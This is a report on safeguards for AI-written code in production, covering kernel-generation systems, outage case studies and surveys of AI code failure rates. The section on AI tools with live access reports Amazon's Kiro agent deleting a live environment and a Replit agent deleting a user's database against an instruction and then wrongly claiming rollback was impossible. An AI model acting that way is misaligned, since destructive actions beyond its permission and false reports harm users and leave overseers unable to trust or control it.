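Google has used AlphaEvolve on several other parts of its infrastructure, and the available checks differ widely. For Gemini training, AlphaEvolve found a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks. The rule changes the size of the blocks but not the calculation, so a bad choice should only slow training. The search used half of a collection of real input sizes, and Google kept the other half for testing. The matrix multiplication kernel became 23% faster on average and Gemini's training time fell by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of training time.

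AlphaEvolve also rewrote low-level code for FlashAttention, a heavily used kernel in language models, and made it 32% faster. The changes could have made the calculation wrong, so Google compared every candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, a review that few companies could do for every kernel.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, describes two more of the system's results: new rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, and a circuit that is now part of Google's next AI chip. A feature flag cannot switch off a circuit in a finished chip, so all the checking has to happen before manufacture. AlphaEvolve also changed how Google's Spanner database merges its stored files, which cut the extra data the database writes to disk by 20%. Databases can often write less by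 merging files less frequently, but this may slow reads or use more space. Google DeepMind gives no figures for either effect.

Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve. The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a script that tests and scores each candidate, so the quality of the gate depends on the customer. The payments company Klarna searched nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, and a search that large creates many chances for a flawed candidate to pass through any gap in the evaluator. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. Most of the other customers quoted in the announcement report a percentage gain without explaining how they checked for harm.

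### AI-written kernels at Meta

Meta runs its advertising models on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on its own MTIA chips, and each type needs different kernels. The company's KernelEvolve system uses language models to write these kernels. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026) reports that the new kernels let one advertising model handle over 60% more requests on Nvidia chips and sped up another model's training on MTIA by over 25%. The code serves trillions of requests a day.

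In the search that *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes, a candidate kernel's score is the running time of the ordinary version in PyTorch, a standard library for AI models, divided by the candidate's running time. A kernel that crashes or gives wrong answers scores zero.

Exact agreement is usually too strict, because computers round the result of each step and a faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Meta's blog post refers to "bitwise accuracy", but the paper describes a comparison with a tolerance. A new value passes if

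|new − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

For one convolution kernel, the absolute tolerance a was 0.0001 and the relative tolerance r was 0.0005. If the reference value is 2, the kernel's output can be wrong by 0.0011 and still pass. If the reference value is 0.00005, an output of zero passes, so a kernel that does no work can pass when the correct answers are very small.

Other researchers have found that many AI-written kernels that pass weak tests are faulty. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports applying twelve stricter checks to a public collection of kernels that the generating system had already accepted. Of these, 39.5% were broken in ways that could not be put down to the choice of error tolerance. In *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark based on production software, only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Speedups of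 up to 6.6 times also shrank to at most 1.25 times for the complete program. Some of that loss is expected, because speeding up code that takes a quarter of a program's running time by 6.6 times makes the whole program only 1.27 times faster. Neither result is about Meta's kernels, and Meta's headline gains are for whole models, but both results are good reasons to distrust a kernel's score on its own tests.

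Stricter checks also cause false alarms. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes catching kernels that do almost nothing by measuring errors relative to the size of the whole output and checking how much of the output a kernel wrote. But three correct kernels appeared wrong by 140% when the old and new models accidentally started with different random weights.

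For some kernels, a program can check every answer with little extra computation. To test whether C is the product of matrices A and B, it picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, one check takes less than 0.1% of the arithmetic of the multiplication itself. If x contains random zeros and ones, a wrong product passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions would miss it less than once in a million. That guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, the check needs a tolerance and can miss small errors.

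A proof could cover every input, but verifying a fast production kernel directly is still impractical. *RESOLVE* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agents write simpler, less parallel versions of both the new kernel and the trusted one. Tests compare each kernel with its simpler version bit for bit, and agents then translate the simpler versions into a language that supports proofs of correctness. The tests still cover only the inputs that someone ran. *KernelOPT* (2026) describes checking kernels separately and then inside the whole model, and likewise calls its checks "finite tests, not equivalence proofs".

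One of Meta's kernels has a limit that tests can easily miss. It looks up IDs in a sorted table by always halving the search range 20 times, which is enough for about a million entries. In a larger table, the search could stop too early and treat a known ID as unknown, without raising an error. The paper's speed tests use tables of up to 10,000 entries, so they wouldn't reveal this. Meta would need to check the table's size before calling the kernel, much as Bun needed a test with 270,273 long filenames.

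### Falling back to a standard kernel

Meta's kernels do have a fallback, but it is meant to protect speed. The convolution kernel was 1.62 times as fast as the best PyTorch version on the input size Meta uses in production, but only about half as fast on a much larger one. Meta therefore benchmarks each kernel in advance and chooses between it and the standard version based on input size. The choice also depends on the chip. With batches of 50,000, the ID kernel was four times as fast as PyTorch on one generation of MTIA and 20% slower on the next. A wrong answer on an approved input size would not trigger this fallback.

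*GenAI for Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that companies generally remain cautious with AI-written kernels and rely on extensive testing, fallback, human oversight and staged rollout. A standard kernel also makes a better fallback than most legacy code paths because it is unlikely to go out of date unnoticed, which was the main problem with the shop's old shipping function. Nvidia and the PyTorch developers keep updating their libraries, and Meta uses them every day for the inputs its own kernels handle badly.

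This advantage is smallest on Meta's own chips, where AI-written kernels are most useful. The older MTIA generation has no standard version of several operations that the ID kernel replaces, so the fallback has to run on an ordinary processor. For one production model, moving this kind of work to separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to Meta's limit of 100.

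## Outage reports: where the safeguards were missing or failed

As far as the operators have disclosed, AI tools played a part only in the Amazon and Replit cases at the end of this section. The Knight Capital (2012) and TSB (2018) outages happened before coding agents existed. Google and Cloudflare traced theirs to ordinary software faults, and Microsoft denied that AI caused its major outage in November 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. These outages are still evidence about the safeguards, which work the same way whoever wrote the code.

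Outage reports can show how a safeguard fails, but they are little help in estimating how often. Companies seldom publish reports on releases that a canary stopped. CloudKitchens' canaries blocked more than 1,100 releases in one quarter, which are known publicly only as that total. Suppose companies make 10,000 faulty changes. If safeguards stop 99% of them, 100 outages follow, and if they stop half, 5,000 follow. In both cases, every outage report would describe a safeguard that was missing or failed.

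### Google Cloud: staged installation, worldwide first use

On 12 June 2025, hundreds of Google services began returning errors. The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks requests against each customer's quotas. Google had added a new kind of quota check two weeks earlier and released it region by region. The rollout did not expose the fault because only a certain kind of policy could trigger the new code, and no such policy existed yet. In its report, quoted by Willison (2025), Google admits that the code had neither proper error handling nor a feature flag.

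A policy with blank fields triggered the outage. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, because quotas apply worldwide. The new code crashed when it tried to read a blank field, and each copy of the program crashed again when it restarted and read the same policy. Google had installed the code in stages, but it was first used in every region at once.

Google did have a kill switch. Cyber Security News reports that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and used this "red-button" switch to turn the check off within 40 minutes. According to ilert, which sells incident-management software, most regions recovered within two hours. The us-central1 region took longer because of retry traffic.

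ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment. That would have required test data that included a policy with blank fields. If the bad policy had arrived while the check was on in only one region, a flag would have limited the crash to that region. Once the check was on everywhere, a flag would have done no more than the red button did. Error handling would have kept working after the rollout ended. Google promised to require flags on critical programs, to copy data like the policy in stages and to let requests through when the quota check itself fails.

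### Data and configuration that skip the stages

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies' sites. Its servers use a machine-learning model to tell bots from people, and a file lists the features, or request traits, the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every server because attackers change tactics quickly.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions in the database that supplies the file, which caused the query that builds it to return duplicate rows. The file normally holds about 60 features, and the proxy, the program that handles requests, reserves memory for 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The duplicates pushed the file past that limit. The proxy checked the limit but had no code to handle a file that exceeded it, so it crashed. The proxy's code was in Rust, whose compiler accepts code that takes a value if there is one and crashes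 otherwise.

Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but this did not limit the damage because each faulty file went to the whole network. If 5% of the database machines had the change, one file in 20 would be faulty, and the whole network would fail for five minutes in every 100 on average, whereas an ordinary canary would give the faulty version to only 5% of users. The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. The network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down by coincidence, so engineers suspected an attack.

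Cloudflare was also replacing its proxy at the time, and customers on both the old and new versions received the same bad file. The new proxy returned error pages, while the old one gave every request a bot score of zero without returning errors, so customers' rules for blocking bots also blocked real visitors. A canary that only counted errors would have missed the fault in the old proxy. Even so, engineers reduced the damage at 13:05 by making two internal services fall back to the old proxy.

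Cloudflare restored most traffic at 14:30, three hours after the first errors, by installing a good copy of the file. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users, review how each part of the proxy fails and add more global kill switches.

A kill switch caused Cloudflare's next large outage, on 5 December 2025. Engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool, through a system that sends settings to every machine within seconds. Nobody had ever applied a kill switch to the type of rule that ran the tool, and doing so triggered a fault that had been in the old proxy for years but was absent from the new Rust proxy. The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes, according to the company's report. A company that relies on a kill switch therefore has to test it on each kind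 of code it is supposed to turn off.

Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to Microsoft's services and its customers' sites, had checks on configuration. On 29 October 2025, an inadvertent change introduced an invalid configuration, according to Microsoft's review, quoted by InfoQ (2025). Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage*, a repost of Microsoft's notices, reports that a software defect let the deployment bypass the checks. Servers that loaded the configuration failed and dropped out of service. Traffic then spread unevenly over the healthy servers, which made the outage worse, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

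Engineers blocked further changes and restored the last known good configuration in phases. Microsoft's *MO1181369* (2025) reports that the outage affected Microsoft 365 for 8 hours and 20 minutes, from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC. Microsoft kept configuration changes blocked until 5 November while it added safeguards, and set a target of restoring a good configuration in about 10 minutes. Front Door had already failed for most of a working day on 9 October. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) attributes the crashes that day to a clean-up operation that triggered a bug the company had already identified.

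The system that stages a rollout can fail too. Microsoft normally releases changes to Azure Active Directory, the login service behind Microsoft 365, in five stages over several days, starting with servers that hold no customer data. In September 2020, a dormant defect made the release system misread its instructions and send a change to all five stages at once, according to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*. Companies can look for such defects by regularly submitting a harmless invalid change and confirming that the system stops it, much as mutation testing looks for gaps in a test suite.

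### A fault that waited three months

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 began with a Windows update that had passed every release stage. Microsoft installed it in July on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. The update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without trouble until the gateways failed on 12 November. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day.

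The fault was in how the servers used a lock, which lets only one task at a time change a shared piece of data. Other tasks that need the lock have to wait, and more of them can be waiting on a processor with more cores. Under heavy load, competition for the lock used up the servers' processors and memory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the problem is milder. A slower rollout in July would have helped only if it had included a similar load on the newer machines.

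Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions in its final report: less capacity than usual, a shift of Teams traffic onto the Exchange gateways, and the North American peak. It considers that combination normal for the service. Microsoft attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the gateway, to an unrelated issue in its preliminary report and to planned maintenance in the final one. With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic, not counting the extra load from Teams.

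When a server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next healthy one, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Under all the normal traffic, each remaining server would have faced five times its usual load, so restarting a few servers at a time could not work. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for a failure this broad. Endicott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system meant to contain the damage also failed.

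Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary, said the company's usual rollback and feature flags couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier Windows code path. Developing and deploying it took roughly 15 hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Some emails never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). *Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* (Hale, 2026) covers the company's emergency response. Microsoft's planned repairs run into 2027, and some have no date, according to 365Fanatic.

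A working flag for the July code might have shortened the outage considerably, although an overwhelmed server may be unable to fetch a new setting. But few companies would still have had the flag. Even if the update went out on the last day of July, it was 104 days old when the gateways failed, and DoorDash considers removing a flag after 90 days. For code whose faults depend on load, the team should keep the flag until the service has been through a peak with some of its servers missing, or until the team has tested those conditions on the newest hardware.

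Other faults last for months without causing an outage. On 17 February 2025, a code change stopped some login events from reaching the portal of Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps, a security product. Microsoft fixed it on 30 November, 286 days later. Customers could still find the events elsewhere, but Office 365 IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) lists alerts and the detection of unusual activity among the affected functions. When no alerts arrive, an operator can't tell whether alerting has failed or there was nothing to report. An operator could catch this kind of error by creating a known login every hour and checking that it arrives.

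### When recovery adds to the load

Traffic held up during an outage comes back all at once. At Cloudflare, restoring the feature file released a backlog of login attempts that overloaded the customer dashboard for another 50 minutes. Automatic restarts, retries and fallbacks can add much more traffic.

Azure had two outages on consecutive days. In one, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a routine deployment in Sweden on 29 September cleared a service's caches at the busiest time of day. Two defects then made most lookups skip the cache and go directly to a backend service, whose traffic rose to about 20 times its normal level. Amazon's website had gone down the same way around 2001.

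The Swedish outage lasted almost six hours because a safeguard, the backend service's health check, kept restarting overloaded copies of the service. A copy passed the check only if it could connect to the database. The database was healthy, but the overloaded copies had run out of network connections, so they failed. Each automatic restart left fewer copies to handle the load. Engineers added copies, processors and memory, but this did not solve the problem. At 15:40 they removed the database connection from the health check, and the service recovered within 18 minutes.

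In the next day's outage, a pause turned a staged rollout into a sudden one. Microsoft had temporarily stopped operating-system updates for a group of network gateways. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed together, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration from a central service. An earlier change had slowed that service, and it couldn't handle the requests. The rollout was supposed to update the second gateway of each pair only after the first was healthy, but the health check passed gateways that had not yet loaded their routes, so some customers lost both gateways.

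Fallback worked here, but slowly. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways loaded the last known good configuration from their own storage and reconnected. This avoids the main danger of Amazon's fallback, because a local file puts no load on a shared system. Rollback also worked. After a much longer search for the change that had slowed the central service, engineers reversed it within an hour, first in one region and then in the others.

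| Time since first harm | First alarm or response | Triggering change or fault found | Effective fix began | Main harm over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 4 min | About 10 min | About 40 min | About 2 h in most regions |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 9 min | 2 h 56 min | 3 h 2 min |
| Azure in Sweden, 29 September 2026 | 14 min | 6 h 27 min | 5 h 37 min | 5 h 55 min |
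| Azure gateways, 30 September 2026 | 13 min | 3 h 25 min | 4 h 45 min | 5 h 45 min |

A rollback that takes seconds is of little use until engineers know which change to reverse. Monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes in every outage, but except at Google, engineers then needed hours to connect the symptoms with a change. In Sweden, they identified the deployment behind the extra traffic only after service had returned.

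More frequent changes make that search harder. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork team merged 1,211 changes on one busy day. A team working at a tenth of that rate would merge more than 12,000 in 104 days, the age of the fault in the Microsoft 365 gateways, and any of them could have introduced a similar fault. Records of which version each server runs and when each setting changed would narrow the search, if they cover configuration and data as well as code.

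### Knight Capital and TSB: no safe way back

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013 describes how a reused flag started the failure at the trading firm Knight Capital and an attempted rollback made it worse. Knight was updating the program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, and the new code used a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

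A technician installed the new program on only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept buying and selling because its check for when to stop no longer worked. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff then removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked. The flag was still on, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

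The firm's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error before trading opened, but Knight had not set them up as alarms and nobody acted on them. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue by investors and merged with a rival the next year. It could have prevented the loss by deleting Power Peg in 2003, giving the new code its own flag, or setting a rule to stop all trading once the firm's position exceeded a limit. Such a rule can also limit losses from faults that nobody has thought of.

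In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from a system run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one built by the technology arm of its owner at the time, the Spanish bank Sabadell. It moved most of them in a single weekend. The data arrived correctly, but the new platform began to fail immediately, and customers couldn't use their accounts online or in branches. The law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found in 2019 that TSB had run some of its most important performance tests on only one of the platform's two data centres.

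A canary of a few thousand customers would hardly have tested the load from millions, so TSB needed both larger groups and better load tests. It also needed a way to keep the old accounts at Lloyds up to date after the move. Without this, once customers had made payments on the new system, returning to the old one would have meant reconstructing every transaction since the switch. TSB repaired the new platform while customers were using it and did not return to normal until December 2018.

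In December 2022, Britain's two financial regulators fined TSB £48.65 million for failing to organise and control the migration properly and to manage the risks of relying on an outside supplier. By then TSB had paid customers £32.7 million in compensation. The bank later took direct control of its technology. The regulators' findings concern planning and supervision as much as software, and TSB would still have needed both if an AI agent had rewritten the platform in two weeks.

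### AI tools with access to live systems

A report that AI caused an outage may mean that a model wrote code that later failed, that an agent changed a live system directly, or that an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. Regression gates, flags and canaries cover only the first case, because in the other two the live system can change without new code passing through CI.

The best-known case involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025, and that it deleted and recreated the system's environment. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was unavailable for 13 hours in one of Amazon's regions in China. Amazon attributed this to user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and that any developer tool or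 manual action could have had the same result. It nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to production.

Amazon is right that ordinary automation can do this kind of damage. On 23 July 2026, a faulty maintenance process removed critical network routes in Microsoft's West US region and disrupted services for several hours, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026). But narrower permissions would only have limited what Kiro could delete, and the permissions it had don't explain why it chose to delete a live environment, which an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. Both the permissions and the agent's choice contributed, and the permissions are easier to fix.

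In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon briefing that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors contributing to a series of incidents at the company's retail business. Amazon disputed the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in that answer, while the newspaper relied on leaked documents and unnamed employees. Without a full technical report, outsiders can't determine how much AI contributed.

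A smaller case is better documented because the customer posted about it as it happened. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones so that an agent working on new code could no longer access the live data.

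Lemkin's instruction to stop was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. A company can enforce the limit outside the model by giving the agent a read-only account for live data and requiring a second person to approve anything destructive. Backups also need a separate account, because the company may have nothing to restore if the agent can delete them with the same password.

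## Telemetry and surveys on AI-written code in production

Working out how often AI-written changes fail requires a count of all the changes a team merges and of those that later caused trouble. Outage reports don't provide this. Microsoft's .NET team has published such a count for one AI agent. Other companies have published figures on far more teams, but those figures seldom link a failure to a particular change.

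### Ten months of an agent's changes to .NET

.NET is Microsoft's platform for running programs written in C# and other languages, and the dotnet/runtime repository contains its core. Microsoft reports that GitHub's Copilot coding agent opened 878 pull requests there between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, each at a maintainer's request. The team merged 535, closed 253 and had 90 still open. To see how many merged changes turned out badly, it counted *reverts*, later changes that undo an earlier one:

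| Source of the change | Merged | Reverted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot coding agent | 535 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Everyone else | 4,251 | 33 | 0.8% |

Microsoft does not consider the difference statistically meaningful. With only three reverts, the 95% interval for the agent's true revert rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%, so its changes could need reverting twice as often as the others, or far less often. By the formula used earlier for canaries, detecting a doubled revert rate would take about 3,000 merged changes of each kind, but Microsoft's engineers had merged only 1,885 of the agent's changes across all seven repositories in the study.

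The two groups also did different work. Engineers gave the agent well-defined tasks and kept more of the ones that needed judgement. Test code made up 66% of the lines in the agent's merged changes and 50% in a sample of human changes, and a bad test is less likely to force a revert than bad product code. "Everyone else" includes 666 changes from bots, such as routine updates to third-party libraries. It also includes a lot of AI-written code, because most of the engineers' own changes now involve AI.

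The agent's changes also had less time to fail. It opened 59% of its pull requests in the last 12 weeks of the ten-month period, and .NET has only one major release a year, so many users would not run that code until months after the count. The count would miss a fault like the one in Microsoft 365's gateways, which took more than 100 days to appear, and any fault that an engineer fixed with a new change instead of a revert.

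The 0.6% also reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agent's. Reviewers rejected 32% of the agent's pull requests that reached a decision, compared with 13% of those from Microsoft's own engineers. Some of the rejected code was fine. In one case the agent did what the task asked, but the reviewer saw from the tests it had to change that the existing behaviour was intentional. The record is good evidence that a careful team can merge hundreds of mostly small agent changes with few reverts, but it can't show how the same changes would have done with less review.

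### Faros's telemetry on 22,000 developers

Faros sells measurement tools and gathers data from its customers' code repositories, ticket systems and incident trackers. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses about two years of data on 4,000 teams to compare the two quarters in which each team used AI tools least with the two in which it used them most. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gives newer figures from a second report, *The Speed Trap*, which covers the most recent 12 months.

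| Change as AI use rose | *Acceleration Whiplash* | *Speed Trap* |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents a month | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |

Faros first described the 242.7% figure as a more than threefold rise in the probability that a merge causes an incident. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* more carefully calls the figure a ratio, because one pull request can lead to several incidents and not every incident comes from the latest merge.

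The first report's figures are also hard to reconcile. If incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more. If the teams stayed the same size, 57.9% more incidents and 16.2% more pull requests would raise incidents per pull request by only about 36%. One likely explanation is that the figures come from different teams, since Faros reports any metric for which at least six companies have data. Percentage changes also exaggerate small increases from a low starting count, since going from one incident to five is a 400% rise.

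In the second report, monthly incidents more than doubled while incidents per pull request rose only slightly. Faros concludes that the quality of each change has largely stabilised. But it may have stabilised at a poor level. Many teams already used AI heavily at the start of those 12 months, so the baseline probably includes much of the earlier deterioration.

The rise in unreviewed merges is worrying, but the percentage change doesn't show how common they are. A team whose unreviewed merges went from 2% to 2.6% of all merges and a team that went from 30% to 39% both had a rise of 30%. The second report found a faster rise in unreviewed merges than the first, but a much smaller rise in incidents per pull request. If review prevented most incidents, one would expect the opposite, although two averages over different periods are a poor test. A better test would compare the later failures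 of reviewed and unreviewed changes within the same team.

### Twice the incidents from better code

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause an incident. Its engineers then start using agents, and the number of incidents doubles. That could happen in two quite different ways:

| | Before | After: many more changes | After: slightly more changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,250 |
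| Incidents a month | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Failure rate per change | 2% | 1% | 3.2% |

With 4,000 changes, each one is half as likely to fail as before, and with 1,250, each is 60% more likely to fail. Judging whether AI writes worse code requires the failure rate, but the company's customers face twice as many incidents in both cases. To keep incidents at 20 a month while merging 4,000 changes, the company would have to cut its failure rate to 0.5%.

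Whether the incident rate rose or fell also depends on the unit. *Speed Trap* reports that incidents per pull request rose by 14.5% and changed lines per pull request by 71.8%. If both figures describe the same teams, incidents per changed line fell by about a third.

### Surveys paid for by toolmakers

Most surveys on this subject ask about incident counts. Hanover Research surveyed 200 American managers and executives for *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. All the respondents had a say in buying software. Of them, 94% rated AI-generated code above human code in quality, which New Relic interprets as a judgement of code at review. 78% said that production incidents had increased over 12 months.

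New Relic calls this a contradiction and concludes that AI-written code does worse once it ships. But the 78% covers incidents from any cause, and the leaders gave no rate per change. Both answers could be true of the company that merges 4,000 changes a month, where the code has improved and incidents have doubled. Every organisation in the sample used AI for programming, so the survey has no comparison group to show how many would have had more incidents without it.

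In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August 2026, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to its use of AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders worked at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey, and the research firm Coleman Parkes ran it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on the site LeadDev, draws on the same survey, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

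"Linked to" covers more than faulty AI-written code. It could include a case like Amazon's, in which an engineer followed a tool's bad advice. A large company is also likely to have at least one incident in six months even if its failure rate is low. If it ships 1,000 AI-assisted changes in that time and one in 600 causes an incident, the chance of at least one is 81%. The chance would be the same for 1,000 human-written changes with the same failure rate.

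Some of the survey's other answers are more useful because they concern how teams work. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Stokel-Walker reports that 79% also said their releases were no faster than before AI. But these are managers' estimates of other people's work, and Undo benefits if debugging looks like the bottleneck.

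Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), a survey of 200 leaders who run live systems, reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production even after passing quality checks. Lightrun sells tools for debugging live software. The 43% is probably based on respondents' impressions, because few companies keep the records needed to calculate it. Qodo, which sells code-review tools, commissioned Censuswide to survey 500 American engineers and engineering leaders, and reports that 21% of organisations have no automated gates, which is easier for respondents to know.

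### DORA on speed and instability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, asks about failure rates instead of counts. Its *change fail rate* is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and its *rework rate* is the share that are unplanned and result from an incident. Together they measure what DORA calls instability. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. More AI use was associated with faster delivery, reversing the 2024 result, and with greater instability, as in 2024.

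Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to publish the finding on instability. DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). The weakness is that this compares people's reports about their systems rather than AI-written deployments with human ones. People who use AI heavily may also work on newer, less stable products.

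DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) is a guide to estimating financial returns, not a new survey. DORA predicts a temporary period of lower productivity and instability after a company adopts AI. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6%, or one more failed deployment in every hundred. DORA tells companies to adapt the assumptions in its calculator to their own circumstances, so the 6% is not a measurement.

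An average may also hide large differences between companies. DX, another seller of engineering measurement tools, reported in the second quarter of 2026 that many organisations' change failure rates were moving by three percentage points in either direction, against an industry benchmark of 4%. If half of those rates rose from 4% to 7% and half fell to 1%, the average would stay at 4%.

### Do teams with stronger safeguards do better?

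DORA argues that AI amplifies what is already there, so good teams gain and struggling ones get worse. It names seven practices that strengthen AI's benefits, including a clear AI policy, well-kept internal data and a good internal platform for building and releasing software. Sev's (2026) summary of the survey, *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*, also lists small batches of work, frequent commits and reliable rollbacks. Sev writes that small batches and strong version control protect against instability, which would mean fewer failed deployments, but gives no figure for the effect. What DORA claims for the seven practices as a group is about organisational performance, not failure rates. In its 2026 guide, DORA calls automated testing and continuous integration key to recovering from the early dip, but offers this as advice based on its earlier research.

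Unlike DORA, Faros found the same deterioration in organisations with strong engineering practices as in those without. It attributes the disagreement to DORA's reliance on surveys, but both could be right. Suppose a strong team's failure rate rises from 2% to 3% and a weak team's from 10% to 15%. Both rates rise by half, so by Faros's measure the strong practices gave no protection. But the strong team has one more failure per 100 changes, while the weak team has five more.

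Neither organisation has published a comparison of failure rates with and without flags, canaries or automatic fallback. DORA comes closest with an item on regression gates in its *Survey Questions*. It asks respondents how strongly they agree with the statement "A failing test will stop the team from deploying the system". Their ratings don't measure how many tests a team has or how good those tests are.

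Strong safeguards can make a team's figures look worse. Automatic rollbacks stopped about 18% of Stripe's core deployments in 2022. If Stripe counted those deployments as failures, its change fail rate would be several times the 4% benchmark, even though the rollbacks protected its customers. Better monitoring has a similar effect, because a team can only report the incidents it notices.

Data from CircleCI, which runs CI for other companies, suggests that teams are getting better at passing their gates. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), draws on 22 million CI runs from August 2026. Tests on the main branch were passing more often again after a five-year low. Teams were also running more checks per change, so the improvement is unlikely to come from less testing. But agents that revise code until it passes would also raise the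 pass rate, whether or not the code works in production.

### The data that would settle it

Authorship is uncertain in all of these datasets. Suppose AI-written changes fail 1.2% of the time and human-written ones 0.6%, but half the changes in the "human" group contain AI-written code that nobody recorded. Changes in that group will then fail 0.9% of the time, and AI-written changes will appear to fail only a third more often than human-written ones, instead of twice as often.

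As a team uses more AI, it usually ships more changes, and over two years it may also lose experienced staff, gain customers or install better monitoring. Comparing early and late quarters attributes the effects of all of this to AI. Dividing a quarter's incidents by that quarter's merges also counts faults from earlier changes against new ones. None of these figures separates replacements of working code from new features. A replacement can be tested against the old version, so its failure rate could be quite different.

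A useful dataset would have one row per change. It would record whether a person, a person using AI, or an agent wrote the change, how large and risky it was, which checks it passed, when it went live and how much traffic it handled. For at least a year after each change went live, an engineer would trace incidents to the changes that caused them, without knowing who or what wrote each change.

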